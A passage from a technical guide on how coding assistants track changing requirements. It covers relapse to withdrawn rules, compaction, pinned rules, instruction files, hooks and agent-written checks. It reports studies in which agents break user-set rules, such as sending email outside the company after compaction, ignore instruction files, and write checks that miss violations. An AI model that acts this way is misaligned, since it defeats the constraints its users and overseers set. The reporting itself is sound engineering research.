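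The researchers had removed every relapse from the training examples, so the model had seen only good replies and never learned that relapse was wrong. They then used preference training, showing the model 931 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same conversation. The worse reply followed a withdrawn rule in about 70% of the pairs and broke an active rule in the rest.

This reduced relapse from 24.6% to 9.4% on the broader test and from 25.8% to 4.2% on familiar requirements. Across both models and all tests, the reduction was between 8 and 22 percentage points. The model's lists did not become more accurate, so the improvement came from the model following them better. Using only pairs about active rules increased relapse to 28.4%, and randomly swapping the labels in half the pairs removed the benefit.

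The headline reduction is measured against a model that earlier training had made worse. Compared with the original Llama, relapse on the broader test fell by only 3.6 points. In a second training run, the difference was slightly smaller and could have been due to chance. Relapse fell more for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 23.0% to 14.4%.

The trained Llama also became worse at following other instructions. Its score fell from 72.5% to 66.0% on IFEval and from 40.0% to 33.6% on the third turn of Multi-IF. Averaging its weights with those of the original model restored most of the lost ability but also brought relapse back to about its original level.

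Varshney and Yadav didn't test any frontier models, which probably keep much better lists than an untrained 8B model.

### Whether to name a withdrawn rule

A user who withdraws a requirement has to mention it at least once. It is less clear whether later reminders should mention it again. Zhu and Varshney and Yadav seem to reach opposite conclusions.

| Test | What the model received | Relapse |
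|---|---|---|
| ReBIND (Qwen3-8B) | The conversation | 13.5% |
| | The conversation and an unrelated note | 14.0% |
| | The conversation and a note that the requirement no longer applies | 8.7% |
| | The conversation and a note that also describes what to write now | 4.7% |
| | The active requirements only | 0.0% |
| StateWise (Llama 3.1 8B) | The conversation | 13.0% |
| | The conversation and a list of active requirements | 14.8% |
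| | The conversation and a list of active and withdrawn requirements | 38.0% |

Both of the notes that helped in ReBIND named the withdrawn helper. The more effective one added that the code should contain only the main function and the helpers still required. Naming a withdrawn rule is therefore not always harmful, even for a small model.

The StateWise list differed from these notes in several ways. It repeated every withdrawn or replaced rule before every user message. The old rules also appeared next to the active ones, separated only by a heading with an instruction not to follow them. Some of the old rules were themselves prohibitions, and an instruction not to follow "no commas" is a double negative that a small model could easily misread. Neither study tested these differences separately, so the cause of the conflict remains unknown.

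Other experiments suggest that repeated mentions are risky mainly for small models. Guo and colleagues tested a message that described a preference as no longer current. When they moved it closer to the question, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the old preference in 36.7% of answers instead of 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it. Mann, Saxena and Tandon found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) that the risk described earlier, that a prohibition prompts the word it forbids, also grows when a long or related text follows.

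Stating the current value is safer. When Guo and colleagues added it just before the question, all seven small models they tested gave more correct answers, with Qwen 2.5 7B improving from 37.6% to 88.0%. This works when one value replaces another, such as JSON replacing CSV. A withdrawn requirement has no new value to state, which may be why listing the active requirements didn't reduce relapse in StateWise. The list did raise the share of active requirements the model met from 80% to 88%.

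The safest default is to compile the active requirements into a new specification and keep the withdrawn ones where only the checker reads them. If the conversation has to continue, the user should state in one sentence, when a requirement changes, what the work must now look like, for example, "The service should have only the endpoints that other programs use." With a small model, it is best to avoid a standing list of withdrawn requirements. Such a list may do no harm with a frontier model, but nobody has tested both methods on one.

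### A procedure for handling a change

The developer, the assistant or the harness can carry out most of these steps, but only the developer can settle what a change means.

1. Find the entry that the message changes. Ask if the message might be a passing remark, or might apply to only part of the entry.
2. State the change and say which requirements still apply.
3. Turn the old entry into a withdrawal record. If there is a replacement, add it as a new version.
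4. Mark everything that depended on the old version for rechecking.
5. Remove the old behaviour from the code, tests and project files as a separate task.
6. Compile the active set and use it for all further work.
7. Check every active requirement, then check for relapse.

When a user withdraws a requirement, the assistant usually has to determine in the first step whether the feature must be removed or may stay. If a change is conditional, the register also needs to include the condition, as in "If JSON takes us over 200 milliseconds, go back to CSV." The assistant can't tell whether that change applies until it has run the timed test.

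In the second step, the assistant could say, "R5 is withdrawn, so I'll remove the endpoint. R1 to R4 still apply." The last sentence prevents a misunderstanding that Wu and colleagues encountered while building SpecPath. They had to rewrite four of their duplicate histories because repeating some requirements could look like dropping the others.

After turn 30, the affected part of the register might look like this:

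| Entry | Status | Sent to the model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3, response time | In force, recheck because of JSON | Yes | Timed test |
| R4, CSV | Replaced at turn 23 | No | The service writes no CSV files |
| R4, JSON | In force | Yes | Parse every line |
| R5, debug endpoint | Withdrawn at turn 30, to be removed | No | A request to the endpoint fails |

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a memory system that works similarly. It keeps replaced entries for later inspection but withholds them from the model. It also records dependencies between entries, so that changing one automatically flags those that depend on it. For the logging service, this flagging would require the link between R3 and R4 that the traceability matrix lacked.

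The fifth step has to include written instructions, because an agent may trust them more than the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which the coding agent Codex CLI followed an outdated project file in 93.9% of its choices, although the existing code contradicted it. Adding a sentence about which source takes precedence raised the share of runs that passed their tests from 89.4% to 100%. If the project file still asks for CSV after turn 23, a new session may undo the change.

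An agent that reacts appropriately to a change at first may still fail to meet it in the final answer. In DynaRev, the five agents reacted appropriately straight after a change about two-thirds of the time. Even then, their final answers met only 59% to 72% of the constraints in that change, depending on the model. The last check on a change therefore belongs at the end of the work, after any edits that could bring the old behaviour back.

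The withdrawal record is also useful if the developer changes their mind again. Suppose a fault appears at turn 38 and they want the debug endpoint back. The register still has R5's original wording and check, so the assistant can return R5 to the active set without asking for the details again. It also has to reverse the current check, or the next test will report the restored endpoint as a relapse.

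## Keeping the record in front of the model

Even an up-to-date register has no effect unless it is in the model's input. Early in a conversation, the user's messages put the requirements there. Once the harness starts compacting the conversation, someone has to make sure the requirements stay in the input.

### How compaction loses a requirement

After replacing older messages with a summary, the harness adds back whatever it stores outside the history, such as the system prompt. A requirement that the user stated only in those older messages is lost unless the summary includes it. A summary of the logging service could easily leave out "standard library only", because the developer said this once, in the first message, and the assistant has never had a reason to discuss it, since obeying a prohibition produces nothing to describe. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) similarly attributes such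 omissions to the fact that the summary is written to continue the task, so an old rule competes for space with details of the current work.

Users can't always inspect the result. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a user has to use a recall probe to check whether a rule is still there. According to xAI's *Advanced API Usage*, a single item stands in for the entire earlier conversation, and developers can then drop the original messages. Anyone who keeps a register should save those messages first, because the register's source links point to them.

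Some harnesses keep more. According to lin-guanguo's *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, when Codex runs on another company's model, it asks the summariser for constraints and preferences and keeps all the user's messages alongside the summary. These are one person's notes on software that changes often, but keeping the user's messages is sensible because they are usually much shorter than the surrounding code and command output.

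### What agents do once the rule is gone

Chen's test sessions begin with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The agent answers with one tool call, which a program reads but doesn't carry out. Seven models each attempted nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. The table shows how often they broke the rule in the four conditions relevant here.

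| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | After compaction | After compaction, rule put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
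| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

When nobody had forbidden the action, the models took it 47% of the time. The rule reduced this to zero, but compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, since DeepSeek and Kimi took the action more often after compaction than when no rule was given. But each figure for a single model comes from 27 sessions, so the differences are six and three sessions, which could be chance.

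A model judge also read the summaries for five of the models. Agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 38% of the rules that were missing from it. These figures include sessions with text designed to disrupt the summary, but three judges who rescored 81 compaction sessions found similar rates, 0% and 40%. In both sets, about 78% of summaries had lost the rule.

An experiment with GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that the missing rule was the cause. The model never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when it had a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen added the rule to the same summary.

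Compaction raised violations most for rules specific to the organisation. The increase was 67 percentage points for a rule that emails must be in English, 62 for the ban on outside email, 43 each for a $100 spending limit and a rule about where to send status reports, and 33 for a rule about which database region to use. Violations rose by an average of only 6 points for four actions that models' training already discourages, such as deleting production data or revealing a customer's social security number. Most requirements in a design conversation resemble the organisation-specific rules, since nothing in a model's training would lead it to avoid outside libraries in this particular service, for example.

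### The summariser matters more than the agent

GLM-5.1's apparent reliability in the table seems to come from its summaries. Chen had three models write summaries for each other on the five organisation-specific tasks, with 15 sessions per combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

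GLM broke the rule in 53% of sessions when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser, not the agent. That goes slightly too far, because Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Still, switching to a more careful agent may help little if the harness keeps the same summariser.

Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Summary length also mattered. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. The 30% in the main experiment therefore depends on its deliberately tight word limit, and a harness that writes long summaries may do better. But GLM also broke the rule in 70% of 20 sessions with the summariser from LangMem, an existing library for building agents.

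Of the four compaction methods Chen compared, the one that kept the oldest and newest messages and removed the middle produced no violations. This worked because the rule was always in the oldest message. In the logging service, this method would keep R1 and R2, but it could lose the response-time limit from turn 6 and the change to JSON at turn 23.

### Pinning

*Pinning* a requirement means storing it outside the history and putting it back, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's experiment this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. A larger run with five models also had no violations, so the true rate there was probably below 1.4%.

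Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Placing the relevant rule among 15 others caused no violations, so a register of ordinary length should still work.

The method has two weaknesses for a design conversation. Somebody has to recognise a requirement before the harness can pin it, and Chen excludes requirements that nobody has stated as a quotable rule. The rules in the main experiment also never changed. If the user withdraws a pinned requirement, it will still come back after each compaction, so the list needs updating as soon as the register does.

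### Where a requirement can live

Coding agent products already pin some text. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, where the instruction file is called CLAUDE.md.

| Where the requirement is | After compaction | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Present only if the summary includes it | Absent |
| System prompt | Unchanged | Present if the user supplies it again at launch |
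| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code rereads it from disk | Present from the start |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain files | Absent until Claude opens a matching file | The same |
| Automatic memory | Claude Code rereads it from disk | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of its index |
| Hook | Unaffected, because it runs as code | Unaffected |

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after each edit, regardless of what the model decides. Everything else in the table is only text for the model to read. Anthropic describes instruction files as context rather than enforcement, and recommends a hook for anything that must happen.

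Chen's results support the distinction between the system prompt and the chat. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, but it increased them by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The memory entry in that test was part of the history. Memory that the harness reloads from disk should survive better, so whether the harness reloads the rule matters more than what the feature is called.

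**Instruction files** suit requirements that apply to a whole project. A separate specification file is less certain to reach the model. After compaction, Claude Code rereads up to five files that Claude has read or edited, starting with the most recently changed, but it restores only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens. A short list of active requirements is therefore safer in the main CLAUDE.md than in a long design document. Anthropic notes that Claude Code removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before passing it to the model. A user could keep source turns and withdrawal records in these comments, although Claude will see them if it opens the file itself.

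Codex combines its instruction files, called AGENTS.md, in order from the project's main folder down to the current one. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that later files override earlier ones and that Codex stops adding files at a total of 32 KiB by default. If a large project's instructions exceed that limit, Codex would leave out the files closest to the current work, which are probably the most specific.

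Automatic memory is a poor place for requirements. Claude chooses what to save, and if a user asks it to remember something, it saves the note to memory, not to CLAUDE.md. The notes stay on one machine, so colleagues don't receive them. They also apply to every session in the same project until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. If the developer had said "remember to include the debug endpoint" at turn 12, the note could bring R5 back in a new session weeks after R5 was withdrawn.

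### What an instruction file achieves

Putting a requirement in the right file ensures that the model receives it, but the model may still not follow it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test which features of the file affect whether the agent follows it. The file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so when they did add it, they were responding to the file.

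The table shows the share of functions with the comment when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work.

| Feature of the instruction file | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68% and 64% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64% and 62% |
| Splitting | One, two and four files | 68%, 68% and 62% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent and present | 64% and 64% |

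None of these differences was statistically reliable. McMillan's analysis gives positive evidence that length and contradictions had no effect. It found no effect of position or splitting either, but it doesn't rule out a difference of up to about six percentage points.

Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce compliance. McMillan's results don't support this for a single, very simple rule, though a long file could still be a problem when many rules matter. Contradictions are worth removing even if they did not affect compliance with this rule, since conflicting instructions can't both be right.

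These differences matter less than how often the agent left out the comment. It did so in about a third of functions, even though the rule was trivial and the agent had received it. Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule, but they made only one decision after reading it. McMillan's agents wrote 15 or more functions on average in the three larger tasks, and each function was another chance to leave out the comment.

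Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If the agent starts at 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, then fifteen functions later the odds are

3 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 1.26, or about 56%.

In practice, the decline was less regular than this. The median first omission came at the fourth function, and agents often resumed adding the comment afterwards. The odds of including the comment fell by 17% per function while the agent built an analytics page, but showed no overall trend while it added a login system. In the analytics task, the share of interface components with the comment fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth.

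McMillan had not planned to test for this decline and noticed it only while analysing the data, so the result needs replicating. The rule was also unusually artificial, and an agent might be more careful with one that affects how the program works. Each session had only one user message, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after compaction, but it does suggest that rereading the file at the start of a session is not enough when the agent has a lot of code to write.

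### Reminders after a mistake

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested six ways to get a model back on track. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 instructions that a program can check, such as "Respond using bullet points" or a ban on the letter "q". In these tests, the assistant followed the instruction until five turns before the end and then broke it once. The researchers applied one of the remedies after each violation and scored the final reply:

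- *repeat* the instruction in the next user message;
- *explain* why the reply was wrong, then repeat the instruction;
- *rewrite* the faulty reply and replace it in the history;
- *combine* an explanation, a corrected reply and the instruction in the next message;
- *summarise* the whole conversation and put the instruction after the summary;
- *reweight* the model's attention so that the instruction has more influence.

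The table gives the average success rate over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Repeat | 63.3% | 77.6% | 65.4% | 84.3% |
| Explain | 63.1% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 86.3% |
| Rewrite | 63.6% | 52.4% | 61.2% | 80.4% |
| Combine | 53.7% | 73.5% | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| Summarise | 61.0% | 79.4% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
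| Reweight | 41.0% | 83.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is the relative gain for Gemma 2 27B with reweighting, from 46.4% to 83.1%. Even the 37-point difference probably overstates how much reweighting helps. Without it, this model succeeded in only about a third of the longer conversations after one faulty reply, yet in another of the paper's experiments it succeeded in 43% to 48% of conversations of the same length in which *every* earlier reply was faulty. One faulty reply should not do more harm than dozens, so the low baseline may have another cause. Reweighting also made Gemma 7B worse, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

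Repeating and explaining were the only remedies that helped all four models. Apart from Gemma 2 27B, the gains were between 4 and 7 percentage points. Repeating adds about 30 tokens each time and explaining adds about 50, so both are worth trying first. The combined message lowered Gemma 7B's score because the model did worse on security and alignment instructions, most of which ban particular words. Robinette and colleagues think the frequent mentions of the banned words confused it.

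In another comparison, the model's earlier replies affected the next one more than reminders did. Llama 3 70B followed the instruction 81% of the time when it saw it once and all its earlier replies had followed it. The rate was 53% when every user message repeated the instruction but all the earlier replies had broken it. A reminder may therefore do little in a conversation already full of violations. All four models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may copy their earlier mistakes less.

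### Showing the model which earlier turns apply

A reminder works only if somebody knows which instruction to repeat. *GraphIF*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, has the model work this out before each reply. The model looks for connections between the current request and earlier turns, such as a rule that applies to every reply or a text that the user now wants changed. The system stores each connection as a labelled link, much like a trace link, and turns the links into a written explanation. The model then uses it to revise its first draft.

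The researchers tested GraphIF on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in dialogues of more than 20 turns. The share of replies that met every requirement rose by 22 to 53 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, went from 51% to 77% on one set of dialogues and from 23% to 69% on the other.

Larger models gained less. On the first set, GraphIF added 37 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 26 for the 7-billion version and 7 for the 14-billion version, which already succeeded 76% of the time without GraphIF. A frontier model might gain very little. GraphIF also gives the model a second attempt at each reply, and the paper has no test of a second attempt alone, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempt.

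Two existing memory systems, which summarise old dialogue and retrieve parts that seem relevant, lowered the success rate in most of the tests. A search for similar text can easily miss a standing rule such as "end every reply with this sentence", because the rule may share no words with the current request. Someone designing a register should therefore include requirements that apply everywhere in every input, rather than rely on a search to find them.

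Asking the model to find all the connections in one pass, instead of one at a time, worked less well. On the first set, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 51% without help to 22%, although Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 28% to 41%. A wrong account of what applies, like an outdated list, can sometimes be worse than having none.

### What to pin, what to restate and when to start again

No study has tested a complete procedure, so the procedure below combines the results above with some judgement. It assumes that the user or the harness keeps a register.

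| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| A requirement changes | Update the register and the pinned list before any other work |
| The history is getting long | Compact at a natural break, and ask for the active requirements word for word |
| Compaction has just finished | Check that the pinned list is in the input |
| A request could conflict with a requirement | Restate that requirement in the request |
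| The task will produce a lot of code | Split it into batches and check each one |
| A reply breaks a requirement | Name the requirement, explain the fault and have it corrected |
| The same fault returns after a correction | Start a new session from the register |

Pinning every standing requirement works well while the list is short. If the list grows too long to read comfortably, the priority is requirements that the model would not follow by default and those that would cause serious problems if broken. For the logging service after turn 30, the pinned text can be the four-line specification compiled from the register. One-off tasks and the history of how a requirement changed don't belong there. In Claude Code, the `/context` command shows whether the instruction file has loaded.

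It helps to restate a requirement just before it matters. Repeating the whole list in every message adds few tokens, but people stop reading it, and the evidence for regular reminders is mixed. Plain reminders brought small gains in StateTrack-Bench, and DriftBench's checkpoints helped only some models. A request such as "Add log compression, using only the standard library" puts the relevant rule beside the work it affects. If the developer needs twenty new functions, asking for them in four batches of five lets the developer repeat the rule before each batch and limits how much code the agent writes between checks.

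**Starting a new session** helps when the conversation history is making the assistant's replies worse. Signs include several replies that break the same rule, many withdrawn requirements, or repeated compactions that leave nobody sure what the summary contains. Anthropic also recommends clearing the conversation before switching to unrelated work. It is better to wait if the assistant is halfway through an investigation whose findings exist only in the conversation, because the assistant would have to repeat it in a new session.

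Before closing the old session, the developer should confirm the register, write any unfinished findings into a file and remove code that belongs to withdrawn requirements. The new session needs the compiled specification, the current files and the next task. It should first run every check on the existing code, so that the developer can distinguish faults left by the old session from new ones.

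## Checking the work and linking it to each requirement

A new session can check the existing code against every requirement only if each requirement has a check. Depending on the requirement, a program, a model judge or a person may do the check, or it may only become clear whether the code meets the requirement when the code is in use.

A program is best for checking facts about the files or the output, such as which packages the code imports. A model judge can check questions of meaning if someone has measured its errors on labelled examples. A person should judge requirements that are a matter of taste or where a mistake would be serious. Some requirements can only be checked in real use, such as whether the clinic's staff can find a failed booking in the logs without help.

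Two of the logging service's requirements need more than one kind of check. For R2, the ban on personal data, the developer can run the service on records of invented patients and have a program search the logs for their names. This catches direct leaks without exposing anyone's data, but a person still has to read a sample of log records to find indirect leaks. For R3, a timed test can measure response times at a chosen load, but only monitoring the service in use will show whether the real load is heavier.

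Suppose the assistant has just added an outside library at turn 35. With invented results, the completed matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Source | Implemented in | Method | Result at turn 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, standard library only | Turn 1 | Every module | Program lists the imports | Failed, one outside package |
| R2, no personal data in logs | Turn 1 | Every call that writes a record | Program searches for invented patients, person reads a sample | No names found, 50 records read |
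| R3, 95% of responses under 200 ms | Turn 6 | Request handler and log writer | Timed test, then monitoring in use | Passed at 20 requests per second, real load not agreed |
| R4, logs in JSON | Turn 23 | Log writer | Program parses every line | Passed |
| R4, logs in CSV (replaced) | Turn 9 | Nothing | Program looks for CSV files | None found |
| R5, debug endpoint (withdrawn) | Turn 12 | Nothing | Program sends a request to the endpoint | No endpoint, as intended |

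Each result applies only to the version of the code that was checked, so if the assistant removes the package at turn 36, the developer needs to rerun the other checks too.

How often to run a check depends mostly on how long it takes. Listing imports and parsing a log file take seconds, so those checks can run after every edit. The timed test and reading sample records can wait until the developer is about to accept a change. At the end, every check should run once more on the final files, including those for the CSV output and the debug endpoint.

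### Hooks and written rules

The simplest way to get these checks run is to ask the model to run them, but it may not do so. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) measured how often agents obey written policies. Claude Code with Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and with conditional ones 64.2%. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Another agent, qwen-code with Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied less than 1.5% of the time however the policy was worded. A rule that always applies is therefore probably better written in the instruction file as a direct instruction than as a "when" sentence.

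Averages like these can hide large differences between rules. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of real instruction files with 6,541 commits by coding agents. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others essentially never. Developers can find out which rules an agent follows only by checking its work.

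The harness runs hooks, so the model doesn't choose whether a hook's check runs. *YUL* (2026), a paper on securing the outside software that coding agents use, says that when a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the action's result and can try again. The table applies the three most useful hook points in Claude Code to the logging service and includes limitations from Anthropic's guide to hooks.

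| When the hook runs | Possible use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Reject an edit that imports an outside package | A hook attached only to the editing tools misses files that the model changes through shell commands |
| After an action | List the imports after each edit | It cannot undo the action |
| When the model finishes responding | Run every fast check and send failures back | It does not run if the user interrupts |

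OpenAI says that Codex offers hooks at the same three points and that users must review and trust their own hooks before Codex runs them.

A hook guarantees that a check runs, but a badly written check can still let a violation through. Programs return a number called an exit code to report how they ended. In Claude Code, a hook script blocks an action by returning exit code 2. If it returns any other non-zero code, Claude Code shows an error and lets the action proceed. Many test programs return 1 when a test fails, so a developer who uses one directly as a hook may see an error message while the action goes ahead. Claude Code also offers hooks in which a model gives a yes-or-no verdict. These run just as reliably, but the model's verdict can be wrong.

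Some rules need no hook because the product has a built-in control, such as a permission rule that blocks a specific command. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, looked for such controls in Claude Code's documentation for 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. A permission rule can block "Never run npm publish", but no built-in control can recognise a customer's secret in a log. R2 has the same problem. Yan points out that both kinds of rule look alike in the file, and developers get no indication of which ones the product will enforce.

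### When the agent writes the checks

Most users would rather have the agent write the checks than do it themselves. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent received one written requirement, the project's code and an implementation of the requirement, and had to write checks and the test inputs to run them on.

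The researchers then ran the checks on several programs. One broke the requirement, and the others met it, including at least one that differed from the original only in ways the requirement allowed. To succeed, the checks had to reject the program that broke the requirement and accept all the others.

| Agent | Missed the violation | Rejected correct work | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.2% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
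| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 25.8% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Consider what GLM-5.3's rates would mean for a register of ten requirements with one set of checks each. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten sets are fully successful is

0.629¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

If the work meets every requirement, the chance that no check raises a false alarm is

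0.849¹⁰ ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

If the work breaks one of the ten requirements, the check for that requirement has a 74% chance of catching the fault, while the checks for the other nine produce an average of 9 × 0.151 ≈ 1.4 false alarms. Only about one alarm in three would be real.

These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary work. The researchers kept only violations that the project's own tests had missed, so everyday faults should be easier to catch. The false-alarm rate also counts a set of checks as wrong if it rejected even one of the correct programs. In a sample of 100 tasks, the rate at which checks rejected the correct program the agent had been shown was 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, 15% for DeepSeek and zero for GLM. At 4%, ten sets of checks would all accept correct work about 66% of the time. The remaining false alarms would appear later, when somebody changes the code in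 a way the requirement allows.

A false alarm takes time to dismiss, and in a system that retries after a failed check, such as ReBIND, it also sends the agent back to change code that was right.

Many of these errors seem to come from copying the code instead of following the requirement. When Zhong and colleagues showed the agents the faulty program as the example, Opus 5 caught the violation in 33% of tasks, down from 66%. Its checks also rejected the correct program in 31% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol caught almost as many violations as before, but its rate of rejecting the correct program rose from 4% to 29%.

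Better test inputs would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the fault, checks written by Opus 5 and DeepSeek still missed about three-quarters of the violations they had missed before, because the condition in the check was wrong or too weak. A user with limited time should therefore read what each check requires before asking for more test cases.

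An assistant in a long conversation usually writes the code first and the tests afterwards, so it could easily build its own mistake into the test. A sensible precaution is to write the check when the user states the requirement, before there is any code to copy. The benchmark didn't test this, since every task included an implementation. The developer can also test the check for R1 by deliberately adding an outside import and confirming that the check fails. Voria and colleagues similarly tested scripts that a model had generated from instructions, accepting a script only if it passed enough prepared examples and at least one independently generated script supported it.

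### Requirements without a check

Tests can also seem thorough but leave a requirement unchecked. Programmers often use *code coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests, but this cannot reveal missing code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that averages all the whole numbers between two limits and returns −1 if the first limit is larger. If the model omits the −1 rule, tests of the ordinary cases run every line and still miss the fault.

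The method measures how well tests cover the request rather than the code. It increases a language model's attention to one sentence of the request and counts that sentence as covered by a test if the model then assigns the test a higher probability. Tests generated to cover the request found 49% and 57% of the faults in two sets of programming tasks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to cover the code. The experiments used small models and short tasks, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

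An empty cell in the method column of a requirements register already shows that a check is missing. The method by Tambon and colleagues could be more useful for finding wrong tests, such as a test labelled R3 that never measures time.

### Finding the code behind a requirement

The "Implemented in" column is easy to fill while the assistant is writing the code, but an older project may have no such record. *Trace-link recovery* means working out afterwards which files implement each requirement. Researchers score the recovered links against a list of correct links that people made.

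Suppose four files implement R2, and a tool proposes five files, three of them correct. *Precision* is the share of the proposed links that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct links that the tool proposed:

precision = 3/5 = 60%

recall = 3/4 = 75%

*F1* combines the two and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 67%.

Another score, F2, gives more weight to recall, because a person can delete a wrong link faster than they can search a whole project for a missing one.

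*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, November 2026) compares several methods for linking requirements to code, all using GPT-5. The *retrieval* method picks the twenty files whose text most resembles the requirement, then asks the model about each one separately. The *single-agent* method gives the model all the code at once. The two *multi-agent* methods add further steps. In one, a second agent criticises the proposed links and a third revises them. In the other, two agents argue for and against each link and a third decides.

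The researchers also tried two prompts, a cautious one and a broad one that told the model to prefer false links to missing ones. The table gives averages over three Java projects. The F1 scores were calculated from the paper's counts of correct, false and missing links.

| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 41.5% |
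| Single agent | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 44.0% | 46.8% |
| Single agent | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 28.8% | 46.3% |
| Critic and reviser | Broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Debate | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 42.9% | 50.8% |
| Debate | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 35.4% | 49.5% |

The best method depends on which score is used. Debate with the cautious prompt has the highest F2, while a single agent with the same prompt has the highest F1 and needs fewer calls to the model. The broad prompt finds the most links, but more than four in five links that a single agent proposes with it are wrong. On one project, a person would have had to review 1,499 proposed links to find 274 correct ones. Debate halved the number of proposals but missed 76 more correct links.

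Retrieval works poorly when the code and the requirement use different words. In a medical records project, the first retrieval step found only 53% of the correct links, and the model could not recover the rest.

All the methods have trouble with requirements that affect a whole program. One drone-control project requires every waypoint to have a longitude, latitude and altitude. The single agent with the cautious prompt found two of the 76 correct links for this requirement. R1 and R2 also affect the whole program, so a developer who relied on recovered links to decide what to recheck could easily miss a file that breaks them. Checking the whole program for such requirements is safer than maintaining a list of files.

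*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides each requirement into its purpose, actions, conditions and results, and has a model compare each part with the corresponding aspect of the code. The model then explains the proposed link and checks the explanation against the requirement. The F1 score averaged 0.73 across five projects, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method on each project.

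This doesn't mean that *R2Code* beats the methods in the table. Both studies used the medical records project, but Banerjee and colleagues counted 286 correct links in it and Wang and colleagues counted 1,156. The *R2Code* paper also contradicts itself on this project, since its cost table lists all 1,156 links as found but its results give a recall of 70.5%.

### Keeping links while writing the code

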